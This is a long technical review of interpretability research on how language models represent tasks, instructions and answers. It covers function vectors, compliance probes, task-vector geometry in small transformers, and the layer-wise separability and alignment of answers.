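Scoring the heads also requires prompts that do not reveal the task, but an instruction has no demonstrated outputs to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia text or an instruction for another task, each chosen to be about as probable as the original. They then scored the heads as Todd and colleagues had, and summed the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads to get the instruction function vector.

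They tested these vectors on about 50 tasks by adding them to prompts that contained only a query. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 8% with no instruction and 85% with a good one. The vector clearly carries a usable description of the task, but this result does not fully resolve the wording problem, because a vector that held little more than a copy of the word "capital" might be enough to turn "Egypt" into "Cairo".

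A sweep over layers showed where adding each vector worked best:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer, demonstration vector | Best layer, instruction vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 13 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 14 |

In each of the two instruction-tuned models, both vectors worked best at the same layer, at relative depths of 0.39 and 0.44. In the pretrained models, neither vector's best layer consistently came first. As with task vectors, these layers may differ from the ones where a probe can decode the task.

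The models mostly used different attention heads for demonstrations and instructions. Of the 20 best heads for each, only seven were shared in each of the two 3B models and only four in each of the two 8B models. That is still far more than expected by chance. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models, which have 672 heads, and about 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024. The shared heads tended to be in later layers.

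In the pretrained models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than those that mattered only for demonstrations. After instruction tuning, the two groups had almost the same average depth. The average effect of the 20 best demonstration heads was also 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the 20 best instruction heads, which suggests that models use more heads to process an instruction than to process demonstrations.

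Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt do not produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors capture. But different heads can write along the same direction in the residual stream, so separate heads do not necessarily mean separate representations. Training a probe on demonstrations and testing it on instructions would show more directly whether the representation is shared. It would also avoid much of the wording problem, because the probe would not be trained on any instructions.

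In three of the four main models, adding the demonstration and instruction vectors together worked better than adding either alone. The exception was the pretrained 8B model, for which the chosen layer was a poor one. Part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. But doubling helped less often when the researchers tested each vector on the other kind of prompt, so the two vectors may still contain complementary information.

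Across the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, but the final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from instruction-tuned models to the pretrained versions of those models. This greatly improved accuracy in three pretrained models, but had little effect or did slight harm in the Llama 3.2 models. So at least some pretrained models can use a task representation that they are bad at building from an instruction themselves.

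### Which instruction, and whether the model will follow it

A model can represent an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it. Suppose 100 prompts tell a model to include the same keyword, and 60 of its responses do. A probe for instruction identity should give all 100 prompts the same label, while a probe for compliance has to separate the 60 successes from the 40 failures.

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction, using its hidden states before it wrote a response. They used instructions that a program can check, such as keyword and formatting requirements. The probes worked on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but were close to chance on new types. Shifting hidden states along the probe's direction made the model follow instructions more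 often than random shifts did. The direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or instruction was, so wording affects compliance probes too.

Their results give little information about the onset, since they sampled only three layers per model. Their "early" layer is layer 14 of 32, or layer 16 of 40 in their 13B model. The term "first token" can also mislead, because it refers to the state from which the model predicts the first token of its response, after it has processed the whole prompt.

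*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probed every layer at every token of the fixed text that chat models receive after an instruction, to predict whether the model would succeed at the task. Although this text is the same in every prompt, attention may already have copied the instruction's words to its tokens. Linear probes did about as well as small neural networks in ordinary use, but they did worse when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length. In one such test, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the neural network's was 0.76. Linear probes can therefore miss part of the signal in a reasoning model.

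*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) seems to contradict both studies. Rocchetti and Ferrara probed three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine kinds of instruction and found probe accuracy near 50% until the response began. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

But their design makes this result almost inevitable. They paired each prompt with ready-made responses, both compliant and noncompliant, instead of letting the models write their own. For example, a request for five words might be followed by a 20-word sentence. Since the models can't attend to later tokens, the hidden states before the response are identical whichever response follows. With equal numbers of compliant and noncompliant responses, no probe on those states could beat 50% accuracy, even if the model had a complete plan. The result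 is therefore not evidence against Heo and colleagues, whose labels were based on the model's own responses.

The layer profiles are more useful, but they concern text already in the context. Probe accuracy, averaged over linear and nonlinear probes, exceeded 90% within the first few layers for whether a response met a requirement such as a word count, a character count or valid JSON. For sentiment, topic, toxicity and formality, it peaked in later layers. Checking whether a review is negative, as instructed, requires understanding the review, so the late peak does not mean that the model represented the instruction late.

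Probes for one kind of instruction also transferred poorly to most others, which is consistent with the near-chance results that Heo and colleagues found for new instruction types. Models seem to represent compliance differently for different instructions. There is only weak evidence for a single "the model is obeying" direction that could be used for monitoring.

### The answer an instruction calls for

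*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) probes for the answer that the model should give, not for the instruction or for compliance. The models judged factual statements under a neutral instruction, an instruction to be truthful or an instruction to deceive. For each layer and instruction, the researchers trained a separate logistic probe on 5,000 hidden states to predict the instructed answer, "True" or "False", and tested it on topics left out of training. Tiwari and colleagues report that accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

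These peaks are easy to mistake for the layers at which the models represent the instruction. But each probe saw only one instruction, so information about which instruction the prompt contained could not help it at all. It had to distinguish statements:

| Statement | Instruction | Instructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | be truthful | True |
| Paris is in Spain. | be truthful | False |
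| Paris is in France. | deceive | False |
| Paris is in Spain. | deceive | True |

The instructed answer is "True" for true statements in the truthful rows and for false statements in the deceptive rows. A probe trained only on the deceptive rows can therefore learn to predict the instructed answer by decoding whether the statement is true and reversing the label. This would work even if the hidden state contained no trace of the instruction.

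Training one probe on all four rows would be more informative. Even if truth and instruction were each perfectly decodable, a linear boundary based only on those two properties would classify at most three of the four rows correctly, as with the disc colors in Othello-GPT. A linear probe could exceed 75% accuracy only if the model had already combined truth and instruction into the answer. Even then, the probe would decode the result of following the instruction, not which instruction the prompt contained.

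The instructed answer can also differ from the model's actual answer. When Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive, it still answered correctly 40% of the time. A probe that decoded the instructed answer perfectly would have mispredicted the model's response in those cases.

### A robot probe that ignored the instruction

A probe can score highly even if its output does not depend on the instruction. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction. Their probes estimated how much of a task remained. The correct estimate depends on what the task is, although it is not a measure of task identity itself.

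At layer 0, a linear probe explained 95% of the variance in remaining time. The researchers then changed one noun in the instruction, such as "pear" to "apple", and left the images and position readings as they were. The recorded robot was therefore making no progress on the stated task, yet the probe's estimates hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone, which is enough when the instruction always matches what the robot does.

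Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained contrastive probes on pairs of hidden states that differed only in this noun. They trained the probes to estimate more remaining time for the wrong noun, by a margin that grew as the original task advanced. In layers 0 to 4 of the 18 language layers, the probes showed almost no sensitivity to the change. Sensitivity appeared around layers 5 and 6, stayed roughly level through the middle and later layers, and fell at the last one. The probe they chose, at layer 10, explained only 33% of the variance in progress. This score was much lower, but the probe was a much better test of whether the instruction mattered.

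The noun was available from the start because the probes read an average over all tokens, including the instruction tokens. Relating the noun to the scene probably took several layers. A linear probe on a plain average of word and image vectors generally cannot detect whether the word matches the image.

The robot's behavior was less sensitive to the instruction than the contrastive probe was. In a separate test, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the target fruit's name with that of another fruit in the scene, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes.

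## Why is task identity linear, and how does training produce it?

Language models are trained only to predict the next token. This objective doesn't require tasks to be linearly separable in the model's activations, yet probing studies repeatedly show that they are. One explanation treats the task as a hidden variable. Every text has some source that the model never observes, such as a rule that pairs words with their opposites, and inferring that source helps the model predict the text. Yan, Yang and Zhong test this idea in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on data whose hidden variable they chose, so they could calculate the ideal inference at every token.

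### Three dice and a triangle

In the simplest experiment, each training sequence is a series of rolls of one biased die. The model receives the rolls but not the identity of the die. To predict the next roll as well as possible, it has to account for how probable each die is given the rolls so far, which is the Bayesian posterior.

Suppose three equally common dice show a six 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. After one six, their posterior probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After a second six, they are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

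Yan and colleagues define a die's task vector as the average hidden state late in that die's sequences, minus the average over all dice. (Hendel and colleagues identified their task vectors by patching instead.) The three task vectors add up to zero, so they form the corners of a triangle centered on zero. Before the first roll, the task part of the hidden state should lie at the center. If the corners were (0, 2), (−3, −1) and (3, −1), the first six would move it to

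0.7 × (0, 2) + 0.2 × (−3, −1) + 0.1 × (3, −1) = (−0.3, 1.1)

and the second six would move it to about (−0.17, 1.72), near the first die's corner.

The whole hidden state is then roughly

h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν_s

where μ is the average hidden state at that point in a sequence, θ_k is the task vector for die k, the weights β_k add up to 1, and ν_s is a vector for the current token s. After many rolls one weight approaches 1, and the formula reduces to mean + task vector + token vector.

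The formula holds only if the hidden states have four properties, each of which the researchers tested:

- **Stability:** given enough context, the task and the current token together determine the hidden state.
- **Additivity:** the task and the token contribute separate vectors, so a token shifts the hidden state equally in every task.
- **Mixing:** with less context, the task part is a weighted average of the task vectors, with no negative weights.
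- **Posterior weights:** those weights match the Bayesian posterior.

Additivity matters most for a linear probe. If a token shifts the hidden state the same way in every task, one boundary can separate the tasks whatever the current token is, as long as no combination of token vectors matches the difference between two tasks. That condition is easy to meet with three dice, six faces and a hidden state with 128 coordinates. A large language model has many more tokens than coordinates, so the condition can't hold for its whole vocabulary. At the answer position, however, the current token is usually the same colon in every prompt, so the problem mostly disappears.

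### How well the sum fits

Besides dice, Yan and colleagues used Markov chains and linear regression. Each Markov chain moves among six states and has its own table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. The dice and chain models have six layers, and the regression model has 16.

Stability held up well. At the end of long sequences, the task and the current token left only 0.4 to 2.5% of the variance in hidden states unexplained for dice, 0.5 to 7.1% for chains and 4.0 to 8.4% for regression. Additivity is a different story. The share of the explained variance that came from particular combinations of task and token, which should be near zero, was:

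| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

In the regression model it rose more slowly, to 11.7% at layer 14.

We should expect roughly this contrast between dice and chains. The next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so the model never has to combine die and token. The next state of a chain depends on both the chain and the current state, so the layers near the output have to combine them. In the researchers' regression on task, token and the model's output scores, the scores accounted for essentially all of the late interaction. They conclude that the late layers contain no genuine interaction between task and token, only the prediction. This conclusion seems to depend partly on how they define interaction, since the correct prediction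 is itself an interaction between task and token.

The mixing formula also fits the chain model less well near the output. It explains nearly all the variance in most layers but only 60% and 52% in the last two. However, the weights recovered from the final layer matched the posterior even more closely than those from the middle. In this model at least, the task stays linearly readable to the end while accounting for less of the variation. The late decline in TD and the late rise in TDNV may reflect the same change. (The paper also states that a linear projection no longer recovers the task from the last layers, which is hard to square with its own plots.)

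Averaging by task always produces some set of averages, so the researchers tested whether the triangle depends on the task labels. At layer 3 of the chain model, they compared only hidden states with the same current token, reduced them to their main directions of variation, and clustered them without using the labels. The clusters matched the chains perfectly. Weights based on the clusters predicted the posterior with an R² of 0.98, the same as with labels, compared with 0.16 for random vectors of equal length.

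### Moving the hidden state around the triangle

To find out whether the model uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden state with a random point in the triangle and left everything else unchanged. The model's prediction should then become the corresponding mixture. In the dice example, the point with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 should give a six a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

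A model that simply picked the likeliest die would give 0.70.

The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures the mismatch between the model's prediction and the target mixture. Steering reduced it from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for chains. Ideal predictions for only the most likely chain would have scored 0.09, so the model seems to mix predictions across chains, but the improvement over picking one chain is modest.

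Steering depended on which corner was assigned to each chain, as well as on the plane the corners lie in. The mismatch after steering was 0.14 when the researchers swapped two corners and 0.20 when they assigned all three to the wrong chains.

### What attention contributes

Attention can make a task linearly decodable very cheaply. If die k shows face a with probability p_{k,a}, and face a has come up n_a times, then

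log P(rolls | die k) = Σ_a n_a log p_{k,a}

We decide which of two dice is more likely by subtracting one such sum from the other and checking the sign. The result is a weighted sum of the counts, so the boundary between the dice is flat. An attention head that attends equally to all the rolls writes their average into the residual stream, and that average contains the counts divided by the number of rolls. A linear probe can therefore identify the more likely die after as little as one round of attention.

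For a Markov chain, the evidence lies in pairs of neighboring states. The model has to link each state to the one before it and then average over the pairs, which takes at least one more round of attention. This fits the results for the chain model, where the task label had almost no explanatory power of its own until layer 2. It also fits a later test with chains whose next state depends on the last three states, where the layer that best matched the posterior was one deeper than for ordinary chains. If this is right, tasks become decodable in deeper layers when their evidence takes more steps to assemble, which would help explain why a rule like XOR is harder to find than a change of language.

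In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a circuit of this kind in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains with ten states. To trace it, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. The first attention layer attends to the preceding state, so each token represents a pair of consecutive states. The second averages broadly over the sequence to produce a representation of the whole chain. The network then uses this representation to adjust its response to the current state. The circuit needs both attention layers and both MLPs.

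A linear code is also easy for later layers to use. Yan and colleagues prove that if the four properties hold, along with some conditions on the vectors, two additional transformer blocks can turn the weights into a close approximation of the ideal prediction. Their construction uses one MLP unit for each pair of task and token. The unit for chain A and state 3 adds chain A's weight to a signal that is 1 when the current state is 3 and 0 otherwise, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. If the weight is 0.7, the unit outputs 0.7 in state 3 and 0 in any other state. The network can then multiply chain A's transition probabilities from state 3 by that output and add the results across chains to get the mixture.

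The proof shows only that such a network exists, so training could find a different solution. The construction also needs at least as many coordinates as there are tasks and tokens combined, and no large language model has that many.

### Tasks outside the triangle

A new die may resemble none of the three. A model can still predict its rolls by counting. If face a has come up n_a times in t rolls, a good estimate of its probability is (n_a + 1) / (t + 6). For example, four sixes in ten rolls give an estimate of 5/16, or 0.31, for six. Because the six probabilities must add up to 1, this strategy has to track five independent numbers, but the triangle has only two dimensions. A model that predicts arbitrary dice accurately must therefore represent something outside the triangle's plane. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, although their proof does not specify the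 direction in which the hidden states must leave the plane.

They then trained models on three main tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks that shared the other 10%. Models trained with few minor tasks treated an unfamiliar task much like a blend of the main ones, but with many minor tasks they switched to counting, and their hidden states on unfamiliar tasks became nearly orthogonal to the plane. The shrinking amount of data per minor task appears to cause this switch. In the standard chain experiment, it happened at roughly 150 minor tasks. When each minor task's share of the data was held constant, the models kept retrieving memorized tasks at every number of minor tasks tested, up to 256.

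Near-orthogonality alone means little, because random directions in a 128-dimensional space are almost orthogonal anyway. Checkpoints from training give better evidence, because they show that training removed an initial overlap. Early on, the directions that mattered most for predicting unfamiliar chains had an overlap of 0.08 to 0.14 with the task plane, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.016 for random directions. The overlap fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 while the counting strategy developed.

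The researchers also suppressed the two sets of directions separately in the middle layers. The figures show how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

| Experiment | Task plane suppressed: main tasks | Task plane suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
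| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The suppression subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component along each direction, which reverses the component instead of just removing it, so the sizes of the effects, especially those above 100%, are hard to interpret. The selectivity is more convincing, since suppressing random directions equally strongly caused a loss of about 3% or less. The task directions therefore pass a test close to the one that Li and colleagues and Cheng and Zhang did not run on pretrained models.

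A probe can find task information in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions. At layer 2 of the chain model, the directions from which a probe could read an unfamiliar chain's statistics covered nearly the whole task plane (overlap 0.995), but the directions that affected the model's predictions barely overlapped with it (0.004). A researcher using only the probe would have looked for the counting strategy in the wrong place. The information in the plane probably recorded which of the main chains the new one resembled.

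### Twelve pretrained models

To see whether language models have a similar geometry, Yan and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including antonyms and English-to-French translation. They gave 20 demonstrations per prompt and read the hidden state at the colon after the query. At every layer, they measured how much of the variation in new prompts' hidden states the 12 task vectors could explain. For comparison, they also ran unfamiliar variants of the tasks, such as returning a word's first letter or spelling the answer backward, and ordinary prose ending in a colon.

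The fit for familiar tasks peaked at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.71. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Relative depth of the best layer | R², familiar tasks | R², unfamiliar variants | R², ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
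| Gemma-3-4B | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

(R² is negative when the fit is worse than simply predicting the average.)

Gemma-3-4B also peaks near the middle, but unfamiliar variants and ordinary prose both fit the task vectors far better in this model than in any other. The researchers note that its hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input. Subtracting the prose score leaves 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.04 for unfamiliar ones, so much of the unusually good fit on unfamiliar variants may come from that shared direction rather than from the tasks. The shared direction may not explain everything, because Gemma's hidden states on unfamiliar tasks also moved around the triangle differently from those of the other models.

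The weights identified the task reliably after a few demonstrations. With five candidate tasks, the largest weight was on the right one about as often as chance after one demonstration, at least 97% of the time after four, and always after 20. This was true even of Llama 3 8B, whose median accuracy on the tasks was only 8%. That is suspiciously low for easy word tasks and may reflect the prompt's format more than the model's ability. The prompts seem to end with a space after the colon, and some tokenizers normally attach that space to the next word.

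The pretrained models provide only limited evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Some of the variants, such as giving a word's first letter, must be fairly common in training text. More seriously, the 12 task vectors would probably fit any thirteenth task badly, even a familiar one. The researchers did not check this by leaving a familiar task out of the set and measuring its fit. The reliable identification of tasks could also rest partly on vocabulary, because translation outputs French words while antonyms are in English.

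The researchers repeated the analysis treating personas as tasks, using lists of first-person statements that fit one of three personas, such as psychopathy or an interest in science. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on psychopathy rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.50 with four, 0.73 with 64 and 0.95 with 128. In a list of 32 mixed psychopathic and scientific statements, the weight rose almost linearly with the proportion of psychopathic ones.

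They read this as a graded belief, but a straight line looks more like an average of what the statements are about. A posterior should not change in a straight line. If each statement favored its own persona by just two to one, 24 statements for one persona and 8 for the other would give odds of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to one, and the posterior would be practically 1. The personas also separated best in early layers, at layer 6 of 32 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where an average of the words might be enough to tell them apart. So the weights in a pretrained model can move smoothly toward a corner without representing a probability.

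### A language without a short summary

The additive picture assumes that the task and a few recent tokens are enough to predict what comes next. Yan and colleagues tested this assumption on chains whose next state depends on as many as the last ten states. With two possible states and a dependence on the last ten, the task and the current token alone explained 10% of the variance. The task and the last ten tokens explained 92%, nearly all of it additively. In some intermediate cases, interactions still accounted for about a fifth of the explained variance.

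This account failed on a language of brackets, where the hidden variable is a balanced string of 20 brackets, such as a longer version of "(()())", scattered among random symbols. No fixed number of recent tokens is enough to determine whether the next bracket must close, because its partner may be arbitrarily far back. The model kept the whole history of brackets, not just a running count of the unclosed ones. The complete list of brackets so far left only 2 to 4% of the variance in hidden states unexplained, while the count left 58 to 84%, depending on the layer.

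Averages over such hidden states no longer describe any individual state well, and the researchers conclude that a task vector in their sense does not exist here. A classifier that combined a two-dimensional linear projection with a small neural network could still identify which of 35 possible histories the model had seen after seven brackets 98.6% of the time. Information can therefore be easy to recover even when no compact part of the hidden state represents the task. It is not yet known which natural tasks resemble chains and which resemble brackets, though nested code and long proofs seem likely to be closer to brackets than a list of antonyms is.

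### How training decides

A transformer can predict well from context without representing the task. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the number of chains in the training data determined which circuit formed. With few chains, the network memorized them and built the averaged representation of the chain described above. With many, it developed an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what followed them. This estimates the next state directly from the sequence, so the network does not need to identify the chain.

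In between, the network first learned the induction strategy and later abandoned it for memorization. Two checkpoints of the same model could therefore predict familiar chains well by different means, and only the later one would be likely to contain a representation of the chain. Han and colleagues found that tasks separate gradually during training, but this trend may hide similar changes in strategy, since a rising average score does not show which circuit produced it.

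The order of tasks in training can also matter. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Each prompt contains four examples, such as "kqzbn: k" for copying the first symbol, followed by a new string. For some models, the training data was split equally between the two tasks throughout. For others, copying the last symbol made up 90% of the data at first, and its share gradually fell to half.

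All 100 models with the imbalanced start learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones did. On new prompts, the other 78 still chose at random between the first and last symbol. The researchers then trained linear probes on the final colon, comparing only models that had learned both tasks. The probes detected a strong task signal only in the later parts of the imbalanced models. They detected no strong signal in the balanced models, although these models did the tasks just as well.

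Activation patching suggests that the balanced models stored the task information in the keys of the second attention layer. A key is a vector at each earlier token that an attention head uses to set how much it attends to that token. The researchers relabeled a prompt's examples so that they showed the other task, then restored one component at a time from the original prompt. Restoring the second-layer keys brought back more than 99% of the lost accuracy on both tasks. The task thus seems to have determined whether the head attended to the first or the last symbol. The colon would then receive only the symbol to copy, with no separate record of the task, so a probe there would find little.

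The routes for the two tasks were more separate in the imbalanced models. When the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, accuracy on copying the first symbol fell to 2%, while accuracy on copying the last stayed at 99%. If two tasks run through different components, those components probably write along different directions, which would make the tasks easy for a linear probe to separate. Because of this separation, the researchers could also train these models to refuse one task with little effect on the other, whereas the balanced models at first refused both.

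Both groups had the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain a linear task signal. The architecture makes such a signal easy to form, and training determines whether it forms and at which token. These networks are tiny and learned only two tasks, so the result may not carry over to language models. But language models learn many tasks at different times and from very unequal amounts of text, which is closer to the imbalanced training than to the balanced training. That may be partly why probes on pretrained models so often succeed.

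## How do separability and alignment of answers develop across layers?

After a model recognizes a sentiment task, it still has to work out whether the review in the query is positive or negative and then produce that word. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured both steps layer by layer in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They compared answers within one task, such as "positive" and "negative", so they did not measure task identity. Separability is how well a linear boundary can split the hidden states at the answer position by their correct answer. Alignment is whether the states split along the direction that the model's output step uses.

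### Why accuracy cannot exceed separability

Take a task with two possible answers, A and B, each a single token, and n queries. A direction u, meaning a vector of length 1, divides the hidden states by the sign of u·h. Its separability is the share of states on the correct side:

S(u) = (1/n) · (number of A queries with u·h ≥ 0 + number of B queries with u·h < 0)

S* is the highest separability that any direction reaches. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy can't be higher than S*. The proof needs only the unembedding vectors of the two answers, E_A and E_B:

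1. If the model correctly answers A, then A has the highest score in the vocabulary. In particular E_A·h ≥ E_B·h, so (E_A − E_B)·h ≥ 0.
2. If the model correctly answers B, then (E_A − E_B)·h < 0. (Ties count as A.)
3. The direction of E_A − E_B therefore puts every correctly answered query on its correct side, and its separability is at least the accuracy. S* is at least as high as the separability of any one direction, so Acc ≤ S*.

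Accuracy equals S* under two conditions. The direction of E_A − E_B must be one that separates the answers as well as possible, which Yang and colleagues call directional alignment. And no third token may outscore both answers on any query, which they call output alignment. (Their appendix prints one inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

With more than two answers, the model is right only if the correct answer scores higher than every other answer. Yang and colleagues bound the accuracy by a weighted average of S* over all pairs of answers, which is the plain average if the answers are equally common. This is why they measure two answers at a time, but the bound is looser than with only two answers. With six answers, a state that is on the correct side when the right answer is compared with four of the others, but on the wrong side for the fifth, counts as four-fifths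 of a success in the average, although the model gets that query wrong.

Even the two-answer bound rules out very little in practice. Yang and colleagues used at most 1,000 test queries per dataset, and even their smallest model has hidden states with 2,048 coordinates, so S* is nearly always 1. They therefore measure how well a boundary separates held-out states.

### An example in two dimensions

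Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "positive" and (−1, 0) for "negative". The two words differ only horizontally, so the model prefers "positive" whenever the first coordinate is above zero. At some middle layer, four reviews have these states:

| Review | State at the middle layer | Word with the higher score | State after a later layer | Word with the higher score |
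|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0.5, 2) | positive | (2.5, 2) | positive |
| Positive | (−0.5, 2) | negative | (1.5, 2) | positive |
| Negative | (0.5, −2) | positive | (−1.5, −2) | negative |
| Negative | (−0.5, −2) | negative | (−2.5, −2) | negative |

At the middle layer, the vertical coordinate separates the positive and negative reviews perfectly, so a probe scores 100%. The logit lens reads only the horizontal coordinate, where the reviews are mixed, and scores 50%. The later layer copies the vertical coordinate into the horizontal one by adding (2, 0) to the positive reviews and (−2, 0) to the negative ones. The logit lens then also scores 100%. The probe's accuracy doesn't change, because the later layer adds no information about the reviews.

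Output alignment can still fail after this repair. If a third coordinate were large in every state and the unembedding vector for "The" pointed along it, "The" would score higher than both answers on every query, and the model's accuracy would be 0%.

Yang and colleagues use several measures to follow these changes. Their separability score is the accuracy of a logistic probe trained on half of the states and tested on the other half. For output alignment they use logit-lens accuracy over the whole vocabulary, which at the final layer is simply the model's accuracy. Three measures of directional alignment compare the states with the answer direction, E_A − E_B:

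- **Singular alignment** is the cosine between the answer direction and the directions in which the states vary most. They take the larger of the values for the top two directions.
- **Variance-based alignment** is the share of the states' total variance that lies along the answer direction.
- **Mean-based alignment** is the gap between the averages of the two classes along the answer direction, divided by the standard deviation within the classes.

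They also multiply the last two to get a composite score. Finally, effective dimension estimates how many directions the states spread over. It equals (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j², where λ_j is the variance along the j-th main direction. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2.

For the four reviews, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Middle layer | After the later layer |
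|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Logit-lens accuracy, two words only | 50% | 100% |
| Cosine of the top direction of variation with the answer direction | 0 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance along the answer direction | 6% | 52% |
| Gap between class averages, in standard deviations | 0 | 8 |
| Effective dimension | 1.12 | 1.03 |

### First separable, then aligned

Yang and colleagues tested seven models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion. Three of the six datasets are for classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), sentences by whether they are subjective (SUBJ), and questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC). The other three (SNLI, RTE and CB) are for judging whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt had eight randomly chosen demonstrations, except in experiments that varied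 the demonstrations.

Averaged over the datasets, separability in Llama 2 70B rose quickly in the early layers while directional alignment stayed low. Separability then leveled off and all the directional measures rose sharply. Effective dimension increased during the first stage and fell during the second, as the states concentrated along fewer directions. The other six models showed the same order. Without demonstrations, effective dimension kept rising to the last layer and alignment rose much less.

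The layer of the transition depends on the dataset, which the averaged curves hide. Yang and colleagues located it by using the unembedding vectors to decode the main directions of variation at each layer into tokens. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the tokens for SST-2 were unrelated at layer 20, and "negative" appeared at layer 21. The label "location" appeared at layer 19 on TREC and "True" at layer 23 on CB, but "objective" did not appear until layer 52 on SUBJ. The transition therefore came at relative depths between about 0.24 and 0.65, so "in the middle layers" does not correctly describe where answers align in this model for all six datasets.

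Most layers after the transition kept the directions related to the labels and removed unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues tried to speed up this removal by keeping only the ten directions along which the queries' states varied most and applying the output step to the result. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points at some layers, mainly just after the transition. This gain is good evidence that unrelated variation interferes with reading the answer from middle layers. For tasks with two answers, one direction was sometimes enough, but for TREC, which has six, keeping only one or two directions reduced accuracy at every layer. The last few layers brought back unrelated directions, and logit-lens accuracy dropped slightly.

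### What the demonstrations add

Llama 2 70B answered 0.24% of the queries correctly without demonstrations and 80.57% with eight, but separability differed little between the two settings. The model could evidently distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without examples, so Yang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by improving alignment.

But directional misalignment alone can't explain an accuracy as low as 0.24%. Picking a permitted label at random would give an average of about 39% over these six datasets, and in the two-dimensional example, clusters split at right angles to the answer direction still gave 50%. A score near zero means that the model almost always ranked some other token above the permitted labels, which is a failure of output alignment. Without demonstrations, nothing in a prompt ending in "Sentiment:" indicates that the answer should be "positive"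 rather than "Positive" or "good". Much of the 80-point gain may therefore come from learning which words to use, as Long and colleagues found when they broke down the benefit of demonstrations. Comparing only the scores of the permitted labels would separate this effect from any improvement in choosing between them.

**Number and choice of demonstrations.** The two-stage pattern appeared with every number of demonstrations from 4 to 24. As the number grew, separability hardly changed, while the alignment measures improved steadily. Yang and colleagues also selected demonstrations whose hidden states were closest to the query's. This raised accuracy and alignment, and the two-stage pattern remained. Similar texts probably often share a label, in which case the model could do better just by copying the labels it sees.

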